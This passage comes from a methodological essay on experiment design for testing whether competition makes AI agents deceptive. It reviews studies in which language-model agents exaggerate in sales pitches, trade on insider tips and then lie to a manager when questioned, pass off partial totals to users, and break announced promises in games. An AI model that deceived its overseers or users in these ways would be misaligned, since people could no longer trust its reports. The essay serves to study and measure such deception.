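The first term covers pairs in which both messages exaggerate, and the second covers pairs in which only one does and it wins. If p is 1% and w is 0.75, about 1.5% of the winners exaggerate, so a model that imitates them will exaggerate more than before. This increase occurs whenever the audience prefers exaggeration, whether the messages come from two sellers competing for a customer or one copywriter testing two drafts.

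The results with the second audience also suggest that the audience's tastes matter. Disinformation in elections rose by an average of 25.4% with the biographical audience and 0.0% with the demographic one, although the trained models gained more votes from the demographic audience. The contest had the same form both times, so a contest alone evidently wasn't enough to produce a consistent rise. Chance may explain part of the difference, and competition might still matter in combination with certain audiences.

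El and Zou also showed people pairs of sales pitches, one from untrained Llama and one from Llama trained with text feedback. People preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%). This is good evidence that the model learnt to appeal to real customers as well as simulated ones, but it does not show that competition was necessary, because the model could have learnt this by seeking approval alone.

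### Four baselines

A clearer competitive arm would have two sellers with separate parameters. Each customer would buy from exactly one of them, and each seller would train only on its own sales. Researchers could compare this arm with several baselines, depending on which part of the competition they want to remove.

Customers could rate each pitch on its own. A pitch would succeed if its rating beat that of a randomly chosen recent pitch by the same seller. This keeps the success rate near 50% and, unlike a fixed pass mark, roughly matches the selection strength of an even contest. If deception rises as much here as in the competitive arm, audience approval is enough to explain the increase. That would not be surprising, since a lone agent rewarded for approval can also learn to mislead.

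If deception rises less, rivalry is one explanation, but seeing pitches side by side may also change what customers notice. The word "silicone" might stand out only next to a pitch that doesn't name a material. To test this, the researcher could show customers two drafts by the same seller, as El and Zou did. Their procedure would therefore make a good baseline for a contest between separate sellers.

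In a yoked arm, the agent receives the rewards that an agent in the competitive arm earned at the same point in training, regardless of what it writes. The idea comes from experiments on animal learning, in which one animal receives the outcomes of another's behaviour. Because the rewards don't depend on the agent's messages, they don't favour deception. If deception increases anyway, the likely causes are practice at writing advertisements, the gradual loss of earlier honesty training, or random drift.

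In El and Zou's procedure, the equivalent would be to train on a randomly chosen message from each pair. They say a training run takes one to two hours on a single graphics processor, so this arm would add little computing time. But a yoked agent isn't optimising anything. If it deceives less than a competitive agent, the reason may be that the competitive agent learnt what customers like, and the rated-alone arm is needed to check this. To study scarcity, the researcher can instead keep a lone seller's reward dependent on what it writes, and adjust the pass mark so that the lone seller succeeds as often as the competitive seller did at each stage of training.

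A scripted opponent uses messages written in advance and never learns. This arm removes escalation, in which each side has to keep improving because the other does, but it keeps competition, since the seller still loses customers to the opponent. As the seller learns, it may start to win almost every time and have little left to learn from. Using scripts of varying strength can keep the contest close. The scripts' honesty also matters, since a seller may have to exaggerate to beat an opponent that exaggerates.

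The last option keeps a second learning agent but makes its success irrelevant to the first. Customers could buy from both sellers, either or neither. The seller would see as much of the other's writing as in the competitive arm, but would lose nothing when the other made a sale. This comes closest to removing only the rivalry, provided that customers have enough money for both products. Otherwise, a sale by one seller reduces the other's chances. Success rates may also be higher than in the contest, so the experimenter needs to match them.

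The table shows where deception would rise if a single explanation were entirely correct, assuming the seller can see the other side's pitches whenever there is another side.

| Cause of the rise in the competitive arm | Rated alone | Yoked | Scripted opponent | Independent second seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice at writing advertisements | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Customers who like exaggeration | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
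| The presence of another seller | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Losing customers to another seller | No | No | Yes | No |
| A rival that keeps improving | No | No | No | No |

Real results probably have several causes, so the researcher needs to compare how much deception rises in each arm, not just whether it rises.

### More agents without a rival

Comparing a lone agent with a group of competing agents changes both the number of agents and their payoffs. In *When Agents Collude*, Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with cooperating teams and found that the number of agents alone can make a large difference.

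The experiment used an insider-trading scenario that Scheurer and colleagues devised in 2023. An AI manages a struggling firm's share portfolio and receives a confidential tip about a merger. It decides whether to trade, explains its decision to a manager, and may then have to answer a direct question about what it knew. In the single-agent version, one agent does all of this. In the team version, Maya gathers information, Noah recommends a strategy, and Elena makes the decision and reports it. The three agents run the portfolio together, and none gains at another's expense.

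Onyame and colleagues tested seven language models without training them on the task. They combined four sets of instructions, ranging from ethical to ruthless, with five kinds of pressure, such as a threat to close the firm or a high risk of getting caught. They ran each combination 100 times per model, for a total of 14,000 runs with single agents and 14,000 with teams.

| | Single agents | Teams |
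|---|---|---|
| Traded on the tip | 35.4% | 68.2% |
| Gave a deceptive report, among those that traded | 90.8% | 91.4% |
| Kept up the deception when questioned, among those that gave a deceptive report | 96.5% | 99.8% |
| Did all three, among all runs | 31.0% | 62.2% |

Deception roughly doubled without any rivalry. A researcher who found the same increase when comparing lone agents with three competing traders could easily have attributed it to competition.

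The teams produced more deceptive reports almost entirely because they traded more often; they lied about their trades at about the same rate as the single agents. Multiplying the first two rows gives a deceptive report in about 32% of single-agent runs and 62% of team runs. If the teams had traded only as often as the single agents but had still lied about 91.4% of their trades, their figure would also have been about 32%.

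This doesn't prove that belonging to a team has no effect on an agent's willingness to lie. The deception rate among runs with a trade rose from 77.8% to 95.0% for DeepSeek-Llama-70B but fell from 99.7% to 89.5% for Gemma-3-27B. Single agents and teams also tended to trade in different circumstances. When models had ethical instructions but the firm's survival was threatened, single agents traded in 10% of runs and teams in 91%. Many of the teams' reports therefore came from situations in which a lone agent would usually have refused to trade, and there is no way to know what those agents would have reported if they had traded.

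The experiment also can't show that the mere presence of colleagues caused the extra trades, because the teams divided the work into roles. Elena received a worked-out recommendation, while a lone agent had to form its own. A lone agent that writes the information brief, the recommendation and the decision in turn would be a useful extra baseline. If it trades as often as a team, then dividing the task caused the extra trades. Onyame and colleagues say they kept the underlying scenario the same, but they print a full scenario only for the single agent, so readers can't check how closely the team version matches it.

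For studies of competition, a group of agents with independent payoffs is a better baseline than a lone agent. The baseline group should match the competitive group in number of agents, roles, and opportunities to talk.

### Building the two arms as a pair

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) is a good model for building matched controls, although its tasks put single agents under pressure without a rival. The benchmark has 477 tasks in simulated versions of everyday applications such as Gmail, Amazon and Venmo. In one task, a user asks for the total of this year's phone-bill payments, and the agent receives a compliance notice to leave out January. The records include a $30 payment that month, so the agent can give the full total, disclose the restriction, or pass off a partial total as complete.

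Every task has a twin with the same request but without the pressure. To make the twin, Zhang and colleagues remove the pressure from the altered task and keep the other changes they made while preparing it. If they had made the common mistake of using the original task as the control, those changes would also have differed between the two conditions. They also warn that comparing the applications' databases isn't enough to find every difference between the two versions, because a limit on how often an agent can look something up may exist only in the program that runs the task.

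A researcher studying competition can follow the same method by building the competitive environment first and then switching off the rule that makes one agent's success harm the other. Using an older single-agent environment as the baseline is riskier because it may differ in time limits, instruction length, or other ways that nobody has recorded.

Even a well-designed difference between arms may not reach the agent. Zhang and colleagues took 24 tasks on which Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had deceived the user after receiving an authority notice at the start, then delayed the notice. When it was due at turn 15, only 9 of the 24 runs received it, because many agents had finished by then. Six runs were deceptive, but the notice hadn't arrived in four of them, so it would have been wrong to count all six as effects of the notice.

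Two sellers in the same market may never pitch to the same customer, or one may go bankrupt early and leave the other without a rival. The log should therefore record when the agent could see the rival and when the rival's success reduced the agent's reward.

The main comparison should include every run in the arm to which the researcher assigned it, even if the rival made no difference in that run, because the agent's own behaviour may be the reason. An honest agent might finish quickly and avoid the rival, while one that drags out negotiations keeps meeting it. The researcher should report separately how often the rival made a difference.

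A study also has to report the results for its controls. Zhang and colleagues report deception rates under pressure for nine models, from 0% for Claude Opus 5 to 24.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but give no rates for the twins. Without those rates, readers can't tell how much of the deception was due to the pressure.

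## Keeping the rival and changing the payoffs

A researcher can also keep the agents, the task and the message channel the same in every arm and change only the payoffs, so that the arms differ in how far one agent's gain is the other's loss. This design can test intermediate levels of competition, which matters because deception may not rise steadily as conflict grows.

### Splitting a game in two

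Let A be the sender's payoff from some outcome and B the receiver's. Together they contain a shared part and a conflicting part:

shared part C = (A + B) ÷ 2

conflicting part D = (A − B) ÷ 2.

Each outcome's payoffs can be split into a shared part, C, and a conflicting part, D, so that the sender earns C + D and the receiver earns C − D. If a sale is worth 8 to the seller and 2 to the buyer, C is 5 and D is 3. Doing this for every outcome splits the game into a common-interest game, in which both players earn C, and a zero-sum game, in which the sender gains D and the receiver loses D. *Cooperative Equilibrium* (2014) credits Kalai and Kalai with observing that every two-player game has exactly one such split.

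To vary the competition, the researcher picks a weight w between 0 and 1 and pays

sender: (1 − w)C + wD

receiver: (1 − w)C − wD.

At w = 0, the seller and the buyer each gain 5 from the sale. At w = 1, the seller gains 3 and the buyer loses 3. At w = 0.5, the seller gains 4 and the buyer gains 1, half of what each gains in the original game.

The weight w does not directly measure competition, though. Suppose two agents work in separate rooms, and each earns 2 by pressing a button that does nothing for the other. Let x = 1 if the sender presses and y = 1 if the receiver does, and 0 otherwise. Then A = 2x and B = 2y, so the shared part is x + y and the conflicting part is x − y. The conflicting part is as large as the shared one, although neither agent affects the other's payoff. At w = 1 each press lowers the other agent's payoff by 1, and at w = 0 it raises it by 1. At w = 0.5, the midpoint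 of the range, the agents are independent and there is no competition.

*Flows and Decompositions of Games* (2010) criticizes the split on related grounds, because the split doesn't separate payoffs that affect a player's choices from payoffs that don't. *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games* (2016) divides games into four parts instead. One part contains games strategically equivalent to both a zero-sum game and a common-interest game, as the button game is. The two parts of the simple split can also differ in size. In a three-action example from *Chaos of Learning Beyond Zero-sum and Coordination via Game Decompositions* (2020), the conflicting part is four times as large as what remains of the shared part after removing a component that doesn't affect the analysis of learning. Weighting the two parts equally would leave that game mostly competitive.

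The simple split is still a convenient way to generate a range of games, but the researcher should report how much one agent's success lowers the other's payoff at each weight.

The formula covers only two players. In larger groups, the researcher can reward each agent with a mixture of its own payoff and the group's average, or subtract part of the others' average from its payoff to strengthen competition. Researchers can also vary competition without a payoff table, as with robots evolved under different selection rules.

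### Matching the mean, the spread and the stakes

Changing the weight changes the players' total payoff as well as the conflict between them. In the sales example, the two players earn 10 between them at w = 0 and nothing at w = 1. If other outcomes follow the same pattern, agents in the zero-sum arm also earn less, and the researcher can't tell whether competition or scarcity caused any deception.

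Adding a constant to all of a player's payoffs restores the average without changing which choice is best. The constant may still affect a language model that reads the numbers, or a learning algorithm that responds differently when every reward is negative, so it makes sense to give every arm the same average payoff under some reference behaviour, such as random play.

The spread of payoffs also needs attention. If the shared and conflicting parts vary equally and independently, the variance of each player's payoff is

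(1 − w)² + w²

times the variance of either part. At w = 0.5 this is one half, so the standard deviation falls to 71% of its value at either end. Agents in the middle arms would then get a weaker learning signal. Dividing the payoffs by the square root of the expression above corrects this. The correction holds only for the reference behaviour, since trained agents reach some outcomes more often than others, so the researcher should also log the mean and spread of the rewards throughout training.

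The stakes are how much the receiver's response changes the sender's payoff. The sender's payoffs can have the same mean and spread in two games even though they depend on the receiver's response in the first and on luck in the second. Lying can benefit the sender only in the first game.

### Why deception may peak at partial conflict

Suppose a coin lies under the left or the right cup with equal probability. The sender sees where it is and sends the message "left" or "right". The receiver then picks a cup, earning 5 if it finds the coin and losing 5 if it doesn't. In the shared-interest version the sender gets the same payoff as the receiver, and in the zero-sum version the sender gets the negative of that payoff.

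| Sender's average payoff | Shared interest | Zero-sum |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the truth, and the receiver believes it | +5 | −5 |
| Lies, and the receiver believes it | −5 | +5 |
| Sends any message, and the receiver ignores it | 0 | 0 |

The two versions match well because, when the receiver guesses, each player's payoff has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5 in both. When the receiver believes a lie, the sender loses 10 under shared interest and gains 10 in the zero-sum version.

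But a receiver that learns from experience won't go on believing lies. If 90% of the messages are false, it does best to pick the cup the sender didn't name, and then the sender does best to tell the truth. The players can settle only when the messages carry no information. At that point a lie earns the sender the same as the truth, so it might choose messages at random, in which case half of them would be false, or always say "left". The rate of false messages in a zero-sum arm can therefore be high even when nobody is being misled.

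Weighting the payoffs doesn't produce partial conflict in this game. When the receiver finds the coin, the sender earns 5(1 − 2w), while the receiver's payoffs stay at 5 and −5 for every w. The sender is therefore indifferent at w = 0.5, and each of the other intermediate games differs from the extreme on its side only in how much the sender has at stake.

A better method is to vary the payoffs between rounds instead of blending them within each round. The sender gains when the receiver is wrong in a share q of the rounds, and when the receiver is right in the rest. Only the sender knows which kind of round it is. Every round then has full stakes. Some real relationships work like this. For example, an adviser may share a client's interests except when one particular product pays a commission.

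If the receiver follows the messages, the sender does best to lie in the opposed rounds and tell the truth in the others. A share 1 − q of the messages is then true, so following every message earns the receiver 5(1 − 2q) on average. This beats guessing as long as q is below one half. Above one half, no stable arrangement lets the messages inform the receiver.

| Rounds with opposed interests | Following messages pays | Successful lies per 100 rounds | Sender's average payoff | Receiver's average payoff |
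|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Yes | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 20% | Yes | 20 | 5 | 3 |
| 40% | Yes | 40 | 5 | 1 |
| 60% | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100% | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Successful deception is most common when interests conflict in just under half of the rounds. The honest rounds make the lies believable, and when there are too few of them the receiver ignores the messages. Researchers who compared only conflict in every round with conflict in none would find no successful deception in either condition, and might conclude that competition made no difference. They need to test several levels in between and count both the false messages and the wrong choices those messages caused.

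The peak depends on the receiver learning to protect itself. If the receiver believed every message, successful lies would rise to 100 per 100 rounds. Trained agents probably fall between these two cases, especially early in training, before receivers have had time to adapt.

Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games*, calculated how much a player can gain from deceiving an opponent that never catches on. The deception works through actions, not messages. A player behaves in one way until the opponent expects it and then switches, like a pool shark who loses a few games before playing for money. In the experiments, the opponent always chooses the action that would have earned it most against the player's past actions. The "deception bonus" is

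payoff from the best possible sequence of actions − payoff from the best strategy the player could announce in advance and keep to.

The announced strategy may be random, such as choosing each action half the time.

One of their examples resembles Matching Pennies, a game in which one player wins if two choices match and the other wins if they differ. The best announced strategy is to choose at random between two actions, a and b, which earns 0 on average. A player who alternates between them does much better, earning 1 in roughly every second round for as long as the game lasts. When b has been the more common choice, the opponent prepares for b, and the player earns 1 by choosing a. The counts are then level, so the opponent makes a safe choice, and the player chooses b again to restart the cycle.

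Ahmadi and colleagues then generated random games with payoffs between −1 and 1, 500 for each setting. In the zero-sum games, one player's payoffs were the negative of the other's. In the general-sum games, they drew the two players' payoffs independently. The average bonus was much larger in the zero-sum games and rose with the number of available actions, but it stayed low and fairly flat in the general-sum games. In both kinds of game, it grew roughly in line with the number of rounds.

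This comparison matches payoffs well, since each player's own payoffs have the same distribution in both kinds of game. But it has no common-interest arm, and independently drawn payoffs are on average neither aligned nor opposed. The bonus also depends on how much a player can earn without deceiving. In a zero-sum game, the opponent can use an announcement against the player, while in a general-sum game, an announcement can steer both players towards an outcome that suits them. Honest play may therefore already earn more in general-sum games, which leaves less for deception to add.

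The result is good evidence that conflict raises the reward for deceiving a predictable opponent, but it doesn't show what two agents would do if both were learning. Ahmadi and colleagues also give a game with no bonus, in which one action is always best for the opponent, whatever it expects. An experimenter should check that the receiver's best choice depends on what it believes in every arm, because otherwise a deceiver has nothing to influence.

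### How conflict limits information

In the cup game, the players' interests in each round either coincide or clash completely. In 1982, the economists Crawford and Sobel studied a milder conflict, in which the sender wants the receiver to respond to the facts but always lean slightly in one direction. For example, a manager might want head office to base funding on real needs but always give slightly more than is needed.

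In a simple version, the sender sees a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The receiver wants to choose that number, and the sender wants it to choose the number plus a bias b. Precise reports can't survive, because if the receiver believed them, the sender would add b to each one. A vaguer report can. Suppose the sender says only "low" or "high", with a border at x. The receiver does best to choose the middle of the range it hears about, which is x/2 after "low" and (1 + x)/2 after "high". For the border to be stable, a sender exactly on it must find both responses equally good, so the choice it wants, x + b, must lie halfway between them:

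x + b = x/2 + 1/4, which gives x = 1/2 − 2b.

With a bias of 0.1, the border is at 0.3, and the sender can tell the receiver only whether the number is above or below it. With a bias of 0.25 or more, there is no border, so no message can be informative.

*Emergent Communication under Competition* (Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues, 2021) summarises the general result that less information can pass between sender and receiver as their interests diverge, and none can pass once they diverge too far. In this theory, conflict makes messages vague but doesn't create false beliefs, because the receiver knows what "high" means. More competition could therefore lead to fewer outright lies simply because senders say less.

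The theory describes equilibria, in which neither player can gain by changing its behaviour alone, but agents in training may never reach one. Noukhovitch and colleagues cite a proof by Wagner that signals that keep changing can convey some information even in a zero-sum game. To find out what learning agents do, they trained a sender and a receiver at several levels of conflict.

The game takes place on a circle. The sender sees its own target, a random point, and sends one symbol from a fixed vocabulary. The receiver's target lies b degrees further round, but the receiver sees only the symbol before choosing a point. Each agent's loss is the angle between that point and its own target. At b = 0° the targets coincide, so both agents have the same loss. At b = 180° any reduction in one agent's loss increases the other's by the same amount.

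If the messages carry no information, each agent's losses are spread evenly from 0° to 180°, with an average of 90°, whatever the bias. The bias changes only how the two agents' losses relate to each other.

Noukhovitch and colleagues tested seven biases, 30° apart. Both agents were small neural networks, each trained only on its own loss. For each bias, the researchers tried 100 combinations of settings, such as learning rate and network size, averaged each over five runs, and reported the combination with the lowest total loss. Communication decreased as conflict grew. It became erratic and negligible at around 120°, and at 180° the messages were uninformative after some early instability.

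Part of this pattern follows from arithmetic. Even with perfect information, the two losses must add up to at least b, compared with 180° when the receiver guesses. The agents can reduce their combined loss by at most 180° when b is 0°, 60° when it is 120°, and nothing when it is 180°. When b is 180°, the total is the same whether the receiver guesses or has perfect information, so the evidence that messages were uninformative has to come from the agents' separate losses. Training a new network to predict the target from the messages would measure this more directly. Choosing settings by the lowest total loss also favours runs in which the agents cooperated, so the results show what the agents could achieve rather than what they typically did.

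The experiment can't count lies, since the symbols have no meaning until the agents give them one. But it does suggest a strict test for deception without an agreed language. If the receiver's average loss stays above 90°, the messages are leading it astray, and it would do better to ignore them. (The test misses senders who mislead only occasionally, as in the cup game with 20% opposed rounds.)

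Noukhovitch and colleagues found exploitation in the other direction. When they let the sender use a continuous number instead of a symbol, receivers at 120° and 150° found their own targets almost perfectly, while senders did worse than with no communication. The researchers call this manipulation and warn that standard measures would have scored it as excellent communication. Most of it disappeared when they changed a detail of how the sender's network learnt the amount of noise in its messages, which made the sender a better learner without changing the payoffs. A competitive arm can evidently give a misleading result because one side has trouble learning, so it is worth trying more than one agent design.

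### When one side does better without messages

*Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao et al., 2018) had already changed the payoffs while keeping the agents, task and channel the same. Two agents divide a pool of three kinds of items, with up to five of each. Each agent has its own private values for the items, from 0 to 10. They take turns proposing a division until one accepts, and both get nothing if they run out of turns or agree on an impossible split. Selfish agents are rewarded for the value of the items they receive, while prosocial agents are rewarded for the combined value of both agents' items.

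The prosocial agents learnt to communicate through a channel where sending messages carried no penalty, but the selfish agents did not learn to use it effectively. Cao and colleagues suggested that the game might be too competitive, or that selfish agents needed to meet repeatedly. The comparison isn't fully matched, because each prosocial agent received the total of both agents' payoffs, which is about twice as large as a single payoff. Giving each prosocial agent the average instead would make the match closer.

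Noukhovitch and colleagues reran the selfish version and proposed a different explanation. The agent that moved first took nearly everything when there was no communication, but the agents divided the items almost evenly when they could see each other's proposals. The first agent therefore had a good reason to hide its proposals.

To test this, the researchers replaced the free messages with a simple channel. Each agent could reveal or hide each part of its proposal, so learning to communicate meant learning to hide nothing. The second agent tended to reveal its proposals, and the first hid everything. The result was the same lopsided division as with no channel. This is strong evidence that the first agent had learnt to withhold information rather than failed to learn a language.

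They then changed how the game ended, so that an agent had to accept by repeating the other's last proposal instead of sending a separate signal. Without communication, both agents now did equally badly, so both had something to gain from talking. Although their interests still conflicted, selfish agents learnt to use the free messages, and both earned more than they did without them.

The reanalysis is persuasive, but Noukhovitch and colleagues couldn't reproduce two results from the original experiment, despite several weeks of work and help from the original researchers. In that experiment, the second agent dominated without communication, and free messages led to a fairly even but unstable division.

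An experiment on deception should record what each agent earns when nobody can communicate, because an agent that already wins without communication has little reason to lie. If changing the payoffs also changes who wins without communication, deception may fall for that reason even though the conflict has increased.

### Language models and the size of the prize

Taylor and Bergen changed the payoffs in short games played by 18 language models. They preregistered the experiment, publishing their hypotheses and methods before collecting data. In the standard version, the model chose option A or B and sent the other player a message, and then the other player chose. The model's instructions were to earn as many points for itself as possible. Each condition had 144 trials per model.

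The competitive game was Matching Pennies. The model earned 20 points if the two choices matched, and the other player earned 20 if they differed. In the split described above, the shared part is 10 in every outcome, and the conflicting part is 10 or −10. A model that has chosen A gains by announcing B, because another player who believes the announcement will choose A to differ.

Taylor and Bergen compared this with two games they regarded as non-competitive. In Stag Hunt, both players earn the most if both choose A. A player who chooses A alone earns nothing, and a player who chooses B earns 10 whatever the other does. In the other, which they called Nihilism, every outcome is worth 0 to both players. They also ran a version of Matching Pennies in which the other player chose before the model sent its message.

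| Condition compared with standard Matching Pennies | Models with significantly more mismatch in standard Matching Pennies |
|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 4 of 18 |
| All payoffs zero | 11 of 18 |
| Other player chooses before the message | 11 of 18 |

The paper's results section reports significant differences for Stag Hunt in four models (Claude 3 Opus, Gemma 3 12B, Magistral Small and Qwen3 30B Thinking), with a test for each, although the discussion mentions only one such model. The other 14 models may have changed too. Taylor and Bergen chose the number of trials to give an 80% chance of detecting a moderate difference, such as 50% against 35%, so they could easily have missed a smaller one.

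Stag Hunt is not an ideal contrast. It isn't a common-interest game, since a player who chooses A alone earns 0 while the other earns 10. Mismatch was also fairly common, at about 12% of trials. The model announced A and chose B in 244 trials and did the reverse in 66. Taylor and Bergen suggest that the models were protecting themselves by taking the safe option while encouraging the other player to take the risky one. Choosing B does protect the model, but the false message adds no protection, because B earns the model 10 points either way. The message only risks leaving the other player with nothing. Under the functional definition, such a message is not deception, since the sender doesn't benefit when the receiver acts on it.

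The all-zero game removes the stakes along with the competition. No outcome is better than another, so the model has no reason to influence the other player, honestly or otherwise. A drop in mismatch could mean either that the model deceives less without competition or that it deceives less when there is nothing to win.

The change in turn order helps distinguish between these explanations. It leaves the payoffs alone, so the game is just as competitive, but a message can't influence a choice the other player has already made. The same eleven models responded to this change and to the all-zero game. Both changes make lying useless, but only the all-zero game removes the competition. The simplest explanation for both results is that these models misstate their choices less often when doing so can't help them.

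A better comparison would keep the model's payoffs from Matching Pennies and change only the other player's. If both players earn 20 for a match and nothing otherwise, the model still earns the same points for the same outcome, but honesty is now the way to get it. Taylor and Bergen propose testing a continuum of games between Stag Hunt and Matching Pennies. An experiment could do the same here by moving points, step by step, from the other player's reward for matching to its reward for differing. If the model reasons about incentives, mismatch should jump once the other player earns more by differing. A gradual rise would suggest that the model responds to the numbers less precisely, which is plausible because language models sometimes handle numbers badly.

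Wording affected the results too. Adding "Remember that lying is morally wrong" significantly reduced mismatch in eight models. In a follow-up with Llama 3 70B, stating more clearly what the other player knew also reduced mismatch in Matching Pennies. Descriptions of the payoffs should therefore be equally explicit in every arm.

Even in standard Matching Pennies, the highest mismatch rate was only about 50%. Taylor and Bergen point out that a perfectly rational player facing another would also deceive half the time, but they say this explanation would need much stronger evidence. Random announcements would produce the same rate.

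These experiments test how already trained models respond to payoffs described in a prompt, since the models' parameters stayed fixed between trials. The training data may have included descriptions of these games, as Taylor and Bergen acknowledge. Results from two pairs of related models suggest that training may matter. The versions trained for reasoning misstated their choices more often in Matching Pennies than the ordinary versions did, and responded more to the changes in conditions. But reasoning models usually receive more training of every kind, and nobody trained these models on competitive payoffs.

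### Six games, three models

One shortcut is to compare familiar games, which already differ in their mix of shared and conflicting interests. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran six such games with groups of five agents, all using the same model. As in Shi's thesis, the agents planned privately, announced their choices in turn, and then acted. They saw everyone's announcements, actions and payoffs before the next round. Each group played ten rounds, and there were 20 groups for each combination of model and game. The table shows how often agents acted differently from what they had announced.

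| Game | Source of conflict | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | Everyone splits the bill for expensive orders | 96.7% | 26.7% | 98.4% |
| El Farol Bar | The bar is pleasant only if fewer than half go | 49.3% | 36.6% | 98.6% |
| Tragedy of the Commons | A lake collapses if the total catch is too large | 74.2% | 53.8% | 10.1% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | One agent must give up a gain, or all lose | 29.2% | 61.9% | 65.7% |
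| Public Goods | Agents can keep their tokens and share the pool | 25.5% | 19.8% | 87.6% |
| Weakest Link | Effort is costly, and the lowest effort sets the reward | 15.3% | 0.0% | 25.0% |

Weakest Link has the least conflict, because all players do best when they all make the maximum effort. GPT-5.2 and Claude broke their word least often there, which fits the idea that conflict encourages deception. Llama, however, broke its word least often in the Tragedy of the Commons.

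The games differ in too many ways for this table to measure the effect of competition. For example, half of them offer two actions and half offer six, so an agent that announced and acted at random would show a mismatch between the two 50% of the time with two actions and 83% with six.

The Diner's Dilemma and Public Goods show how little the payoffs alone explain. If everyone else cooperates, an agent in the Diner's Dilemma gains 3.8 by ordering the expensive dish, and each of the others loses 1.2. In Public Goods, it gains 3.5 by keeping all its tokens, and each of the others loses 1.5. With these similar incentives, GPT-5.2 broke its word at a rate of 90% in the first round of the Diner's Dilemma and 97% in the first round of Public Goods. By the tenth round, the rate was 92% in the Diner's Dilemma but had fallen to 5% in Public Goods.

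In Public Goods, GPT-5.2 began to announce that it would contribute little or nothing. Its average payoff in the last round was 5.03, almost exactly what agents earn when nobody contributes, so it had not become more cooperative. But in the Diner's Dilemma, it kept promising to order the cheap dish and then ordering the expensive one. Claude also ordered the expensive dish almost every time, but its mismatch rate fell from 100% in the first round to 6% in the second, even though the payoffs stayed the same.

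One would expect this from the cup game. The expensive dish is the best choice whatever the others order, so announcements can't influence an agent that only maximises its payoff. If nobody responds to announcements, honest and false ones earn the same payoff, and each model's habits can determine which it makes.

The mismatches behind Llama's 98.4% were of a different kind. Its agents announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, which was better for the other agents than what they had announced. They earned an average of 2.99 each, while the GPT-5.2 agents earned 2.00. Counting mismatches still makes the Llama agents look slightly more deceptive than GPT-5.2.

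The other players matter too, even when the payoffs stay the same. Shi and colleagues placed single agents in groups that used another model. One Claude agent among four Llama agents broke its word in 55% of rounds of the Diner's Dilemma if it announced first and in 15% if it announced last. A study that varies payoffs should therefore keep the speaking order fixed and test the trained agents with the same partners.

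Changing one number within a single game would give a clearer answer than comparing six games. In Public Goods, the experimenter multiplies the tokens in the pool by 1.5 and divides them among five agents, so each token returns only 0.3 to the agent that contributed it. With a multiplier above 5, a token would return more than 1, and contributing would be best for each agent as well as for the group. The rules, actions and messages would stay the same. But a higher multiplier also raises everyone's earnings. If all agents contribute everything, each earns 7.5 at a multiplier of 1.5 and 30 at a multiplier of 6. The experimenter would have to scale the payoffs down as the multiplier rose, and check that an agent's choice still affected its earnings about as much.

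## Switching the communication channel on and off

Changing the payoffs can show that conflict makes agents more deceptive, but not how much they gain from deceiving. An agent might win a contest because its rivals believe what it tells them, or because it is quick and would have won without sending any messages. A channel ablation tests this by blocking messages while keeping the payoffs the same.

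### What an ablation leaves open

Suppose a competitive agent earns 100 with the channel open and 60 with it closed. Communication is then worth 40 to it. The agent may have gained that 40 by misleading its rivals, learning from their replies or making honest deals with them. Even if its messages were false, a sender without a rival might have learnt to send them too.

To find out whether competition made the messages misleading, the researcher has to switch both the channel and the competitive payoffs on and off, and train agents under all four combinations. For example, two sellers might either compete for each customer or sell independently, while customers read either the seller's own pitch or a stock pitch for the same product, written before training began. The table gives invented numbers of false claims per 100 pitches the sellers wrote.

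| | Customers read the seller's pitch | Customers read a stock pitch |
|---|---|---|
| Competing sellers | 15 | 5 |
| Independent sellers | 13 | 5 |

Opening the channel adds 10 false claims when the sellers compete and 8 when they don't, so competition accounts for only 2 of the 10. A researcher who ran only the competitive arms would know that the sellers lie more when customers can read their claims, but might wrongly attribute all 10 extra false claims to competition.

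The effect of a channel also depends on whom it connects. *On Emergent Communication in Competitive Multi-Agent Teams* (2020) studied two teams competing at a task that required each team's two members to talk to each other. Competition made a shared language emerge faster and improved the teams' accuracy. Teammates had no reason to mislead each other, so the contest gave them a motive to communicate well. An experiment with teams should therefore switch the channel between teammates and the channel between rivals on and off separately.

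### Four ways to close a channel

| Method | What stays the same | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| No channel during training | Agents, task and payoffs | Agents learn other ways to compete, and there are no messages to score |
| Scrambled messages during training | The sender still writes, and the receiver still gets a message | The receiver learns to ignore messages, and the sender learns nothing from its responses |
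| Messages that arrive too late | The receiver gets the sender's real message | The message may still affect later rounds |
| Messages cut only at test time | All of the training | Agents face a situation they have never met |

Removing the channel during training can change agents' other behaviour as well as their messages. Teammates who can't report where they have searched may learn to divide the area by a fixed rule, and a seller who can't write a pitch may learn to cut prices. The difference in earnings between the arms therefore measures the channel's value to agents that have had time to find substitutes for it. The researcher also needs an outcome that can be measured in both arms, such as the receiver's mistakes, because an agent that can't send messages will have a message-deception rate of zero whatever it has learnt.

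Scrambling avoids that problem, since the sender goes on writing messages that the researcher can score. If the sender still writes false messages, it can't have learned to do so from their effect on the receiver. With language models, random words would be so unusual that they might change the receiver's behaviour, so it is better to deliver a real message from a different run.

Delivering a message after the receiver has decided leaves its content unchanged but prevents it from influencing that decision, as in Taylor and Bergen's test, where the other player had already moved. This works best in single-round games. In a repeated game, a late message can still influence the next decision, and the receiver may recognize a lie if they have already seen the truth.

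Cutting messages at test time requires the least training, because the same trained agents serve both conditions. But Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, warn that neural networks are sensitive to unfamiliar inputs. An agent that has always received messages may fail when they are replaced with zeros, even if the messages never carried useful information. Lowe and colleagues recommend training agents from scratch with and without the channel when comparing rewards.

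### Signalling without listening

Lowe and colleagues distinguish two conditions for communication. Positive signalling means that an agent's messages are statistically related to what it observes or does. Positive listening means that messages change the receiver's behaviour. Their experiment shows that agents can learn to signal even when no other agent listens.

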